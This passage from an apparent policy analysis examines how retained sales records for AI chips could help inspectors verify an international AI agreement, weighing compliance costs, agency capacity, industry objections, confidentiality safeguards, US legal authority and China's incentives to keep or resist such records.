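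At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain fewer than 500 chips, around a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. But an inspector can learn the buyer, the seller and a date from even one procurement contract. If that seller or its supplier had kept serial-level records, the inspector could also learn which chips the university received and who had owned them before.

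### Following up what remains

Suppose the inspectors have accounted for 13,000 of the 25,000 missing chips but still can't find the other 12,000. The records show the last known holder of each chip, but not necessarily the building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise say that tracing chips can often identify an owner without locating the facility.

At this point, inspectors need information from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence as ways to find hidden data centers, and notes that states could use them with relatively little preparation. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Sales records make interviews more productive by giving inspectors specific questions to ask. For example, a warehouse manager who signed for 1,500 servers in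 2027 should be able to say which trucks took them away, and the drivers' answers should match.

The state might refuse to explain a missing chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, and notes that nuclear inspectors can treat it as a sign of something worse. Treating lost records this way would be unfair if the state had never required companies to keep them, since it might be unable to say where a chip from 2026 went. A state that had required them would have far less excuse. The agreement should set a deadline for explaining each missing chip and count any chip still unexplained after that against whatever limit the state has accepted.

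## Costs, confidential data and the limits of jurisdiction

A state that requires chip records will find it easier to explain a missing chip later, but its companies have to do the paperwork and trust the government with their customer lists.

### What the paperwork would cost

In *Five-Year Records Retention Requirement for Export Transactions and Boycott Actions* (2026), BIS estimates that its existing five-year rule takes 102,970 respondents a total of 284 hours a year, or about ten seconds each, at no financial cost. In an older notice with the same title, BIS counted 1.8 million respondents at a minute each, for a total of 30,007 hours. The older total is about a hundred times as high for the same duty, so neither estimate deserves much weight.

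Official estimates can also leave out work that companies do anyway. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency can exclude time spent on ordinary business records if it shows that keeping them is "usual and customary". Keeping an invoice would probably qualify, but listing the eight boards inside a server probably would not if the distributor had never done it before.

An export filing is a better guide to the cost of a new entry, because it asks for many of the same details. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that each electronic filing takes three minutes. Suppose a chip entry takes as long, and 80,000 chips in 10,000 servers pass down the supply chain in a year:

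| Company | Entries in a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | 800 shipments of 100 chips | 40 |
| Server maker | 800 deliveries, 10,000 sales | 540 |
| Distributor | 10,000 purchases, 10,000 sales | 1,000 |
| Data-center operator | 10,000 deliveries, 10,000 installations, 360 replaced chips | about 1,020 |
| Small reseller handling 100 of the servers | 100 purchases, 100 sales | 10 |

The four larger companies would together spend about 2,600 hours, or two minutes per chip. At an assumed $60 an hour, that time would cost $156,000, compared with about $2.5 billion for the chips at 2025 prices. Bar-code scanners would reduce the labor cost.

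The table leaves out fixed costs such as software, training, backups and audits, but other agencies' estimates give some idea of these. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2026) expects each company under its main record-keeping rule to spend 1,040 hours a year on it, which is half of a full-time job. Investment advisers spend about 185 hours a year on their five-year records, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Advisers Hoarding Records for Five More Years* (2026). If 1,000 companies in the chip trade each needed 1,040 hours, the total cost would be about $62 million a year, roughly the price of 2,000 H100s.

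That is cheap for the industry but not for a small reseller. A hundred H100 servers might sell for $25 million. If the reseller keeps 3% of that, or $750,000, as profit, then 1,040 hours of paperwork at $60 an hour would cost $62,400, about a twelfth of the profit. Some small resellers might stop selling AI chips, and others might skip the records. The regulator could avoid much of this by giving small resellers free software that scans a server and files the entry.

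### What BIS could handle

The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which began in October. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would fully close the gap between the agency's workload and its resources.

Auditing the records would use little of that money. If BIS audited 1,000 companies once every five years, and each audit took two people two weeks, it would need about 32,000 hours of work a year, or 15 full-time staff. At $200,000 each, the staff would cost $3 million a year, less than 1% of the request. Visiting data centers abroad costs far more, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for high-risk exports.

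Technology may be a harder problem than money. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's systems as outdated, which is worrying because the agency would hold copies of every large chip buyer's records. Encryption would help only if BIS stored the keys more securely than the records themselves.

One proposal is that private auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the checking of exports. The same auditors could check domestic records. No such accreditation system exists yet. If companies chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would have to repeat some of the audits itself.

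BIS might not be the agency in charge. According to its announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote November's remote-access rule. A retention law should name the agency that will run the archive and give it a budget to do so.

### Which industry objections apply to records

The chip industry has mostly objected to technology that a retention mandate would not need. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), which represents Nvidia and AMD among others, opposed the Chip Security Act, saying it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The statement is about features on the chip and does not mention sales records, although some later coverage, such as Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), applied the quoted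 words to tracking mandates in general.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce could choose audits or inventories instead of location signals under the bill. The SIA's objection is much weaker against a requirement to count servers.

Nvidia may privately consider the proposed safeguards more feasible than its trade association says publicly. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review on November 12 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview. Foster added that the representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

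This is one side's memory of a private conversation, and it doesn't cover cost. Foster also wants the bill to pass. But he used to design chips as a particle physicist, and independent experts agreed with him that the technology was readily available, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

Nvidia's software makes the claim more plausible. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that can indicate which country a chip is in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that Nvidia presents it as a way for operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. An operator that used it could probably produce much of its installation record automatically. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, so owners of H100s might have to wait or use other tools.

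Two other trade groups have made broader arguments. TechNet warns that foreign governments could see remote monitoring as American surveillance of their infrastructure. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council predicts in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as "tracking-free". Both want stronger enforcement instead, and Flynn asks for more money and staff for BIS. The objections apply to records very unevenly:

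| Objection | Location signals | Retained records |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is untested | Applies | Does not apply to bar codes and sales files |
| Some secure data centers have no outside connection | Applies | Does not apply, since the operator can keep the file on site |
| Security features could give hackers a new way in | Applies to the chip | Applies to the archive |
| Foreign governments would resent American monitoring | Applies | Applies if American officials can read foreign buyers' records |
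| Compliance is complex and costly | Applies | Applies mainly to small firms |
| Buyers would switch to Chinese suppliers | Applies | Applies if only American suppliers have the duty |

The most serious objections to records are therefore about who can read them and which countries require them.

### What the records would give away

An archive of every chip sale would be far more sensitive than a record of one sale, which is rarely much of a secret because the seller, the buyer and the carrier all know about it. With the archive, a chip company could find its rival's best customers, an AI company could estimate when a competitor would have enough chips to train its next model, and a foreign military could pick targets.

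Each kind of information needs its own protection, and inspectors lose something in each case:

| What the records show | Safeguard | What inspectors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Code numbers, with the names under separate encryption | They may not notice one buyer hiding behind several companies |
| Prices | Leave them out, but keep the invoice number | They cannot compare sales with payments until they see the invoice |
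| Capacity | Release only national totals, several months late | They find discrepancies after memories have faded |
| Sites | Give the region, and seal the address until an inspection | They cannot compare a building's power supply with its chips |

Prices are the easiest detail to leave out, because inspectors are counting chips. They would need payment information only to investigate a suspected forgery, and could then use the invoice number to find the right document.

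Code numbers work well for small buyers, but the size of an order could reveal the largest ones. If customer 17 received 100,000 chips in a quarter, a competitor would have only a handful of companies to guess from. For the largest buyers, the archive would also have to hide quantities, at least until the figures were too old to be useful.

Hiding a site's address hinders inspectors more than hiding any other detail, and it does little to conceal the biggest sites, which satellite images usually reveal anyway. At those sites, the information worth protecting is how many chips are inside and who uses them. Publishing the address of a small military data center would do more harm, but inspectors would also most want to find that kind of site. The best compromise is probably a sealed address that is opened just before a visit. The state could still disclose the site's power capacity so that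 inspectors could check whether it is enough to run the declared chips.

Governments also have to decide whether to allow other uses of the archive before an agreement exists. If BIS could search it for smugglers, the records would be useful immediately. But smugglers would then have more reason to falsify their entries, and foreign buyers more reason to object. Limiting searches, as is done with gun records, would mean missing some smuggling cases but would make the records more reliable as evidence for an agreement.

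### Authority inside the United States

Congress could use its power to regulate interstate commerce to require companies to record domestic sales. The Defense Production Act is a partial substitute for a new law, because it lets the president demand information from companies about the country's industrial base. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the act to require reports on large computing clusters, including their locations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, so the act is a poor basis for a 20-year mandate.

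The Constitution limits how officials can inspect business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused committed a crime and had no chance to contest the demand first. The Court held, by five votes to four, that owners must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative judge, review the demand before they face a penalty. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers, and the Court left it in place.

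Courts would therefore probably uphold a retention mandate, but they might not uphold surprise inspections of the records. The Supreme Court allows looser rules for "closely regulated" industries, and in *Patel* it named only four that had qualified: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Chip sales are not among them, so a chip law could not safely copy the inspection powers in American gun law, even though gun dealers' records are a good model.

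The simplest solution is a subpoena, which a company can challenge before it has to comply. A dishonest company could destroy its files during the challenge. In *Patel* the Court suggested that an officer who feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing. For chip records, the encrypted copies and commitments would serve the same purpose, because a company would gain nothing by deleting its originals.

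Requiring companies to file records with the government regularly has stronger legal support. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep customer records and report large domestic cash transactions.

When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it required a warrant for international inspections if a site's owner refused consent. A chip agreement that allowed foreign inspectors would need a similar procedure.

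Companies might also demand compensation if the government gave their trade secrets to a rival state. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court found that a company could have such a claim if the government had promised to keep its data confidential and then disclosed it, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing the government might disclose it. The retention law should therefore state from the start that international inspectors may one day read companies' records.

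### Authority over foreign sellers

According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS can impose civil penalties on its own against a foreign reseller, but the Justice Department needs an indictment and usually an extradition to put anyone on trial. Neither power lets an inspector obtain the reseller's files if the reseller's government won't help.

The United States could also require Nvidia to sell only to companies that agree by contract to keep records and to impose the same condition on their own buyers. This would work well for a distributor that wants next year's chips, but badly for the fourth owner of a used server, who needs nothing from Nvidia and may never have seen the contract.

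Some governments may resist another country's record-keeping rules. Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that foreign companies may face more scrutiny in China if they conduct audits or gather information there to comply with another country's export controls. Unless China imposed the same duty itself, a server maker with a Chinese subsidiary could have to choose between violating an American record-keeping rule and angering Chinese regulators.

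### Why a state would keep evidence against itself

China has reasons not to require companies to keep accurate chip records. Such records would reveal smuggled chips, and a state that wants to keep the option of cheating is better off if nobody can prove how many chips it had. The second reason also applies to the United States, which has far more chips to account for.

But a state without records can't prove its innocence either, so good records would greatly help an honest one. The high end of Epoch AI's range for diverted chips is more than five times the low end. If the true number were near the low end, China would have no good way to show it, and American negotiators might insist on limits that assumed the high end.

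China could also use the records for its own purposes, since it manages chip purchases closely and needs to know which companies have which chips. In January 2026, Chinese authorities told customs agents that Nvidia's H200 chips were not permitted to enter the country and told technology companies to buy them only when necessary, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Daily Tech News Show's *US Govt Approves Conditional Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

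Keeping records binds a state to very little, since it can store them at home and decide years later whether to open them. Giving another state a cryptographic commitment to the records is a bigger step, because a later refusal to open them would look suspicious. A government that kept records but refused to exchange commitments would be preserving its option to cheat, or at least its rivals would think so.

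This is a good reason to make the exchange reciprocal. China would want to check the American total, and the United States would want to check the chips that China makes for itself. Neither would have to reveal any addresses at the start.

The case against acting alone is that buyers might go elsewhere. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denies that its products contain backdoors, The Decoder reports. Chinese state media ran scenarios in which compromised hardware shut down power grids, according to rokosbas' *Beijing's Nvidia Refusal*. The dispute arose when tracking was still only a proposal, as Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act and Nvidia had not yet announced its location software.

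The episode is good evidence that Beijing will use American tracking plans against American suppliers, but weaker evidence that buyers will leave. China already had a reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, because it wants to build up its own chip industry. Smugglers still kept finding Chinese customers for them. Flynn's essay names no buyer that has switched suppliers over chip tracking. Buyers also have few alternatives for now, since Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

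The summons was also about what a chip might do after delivery. A sales record cannot locate a chip or switch it off, and the buyer already gives the seller its name and address. A foreign buyer might still dislike the American government holding that information for 20 years, so there is a risk, but it is much smaller than for location signals. The risk will grow if Chinese chips become competitive while only American suppliers must keep such records.

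The United States could reasonably start with its own companies, because waiting for China would mean losing more records every year. It could offer to exchange commitments as soon as China adopted a similar rule, and publish its record format for other countries to copy. If China adopted the rule, a data center in Brazil would face the same paperwork whether it bought from Nvidia or Huawei.
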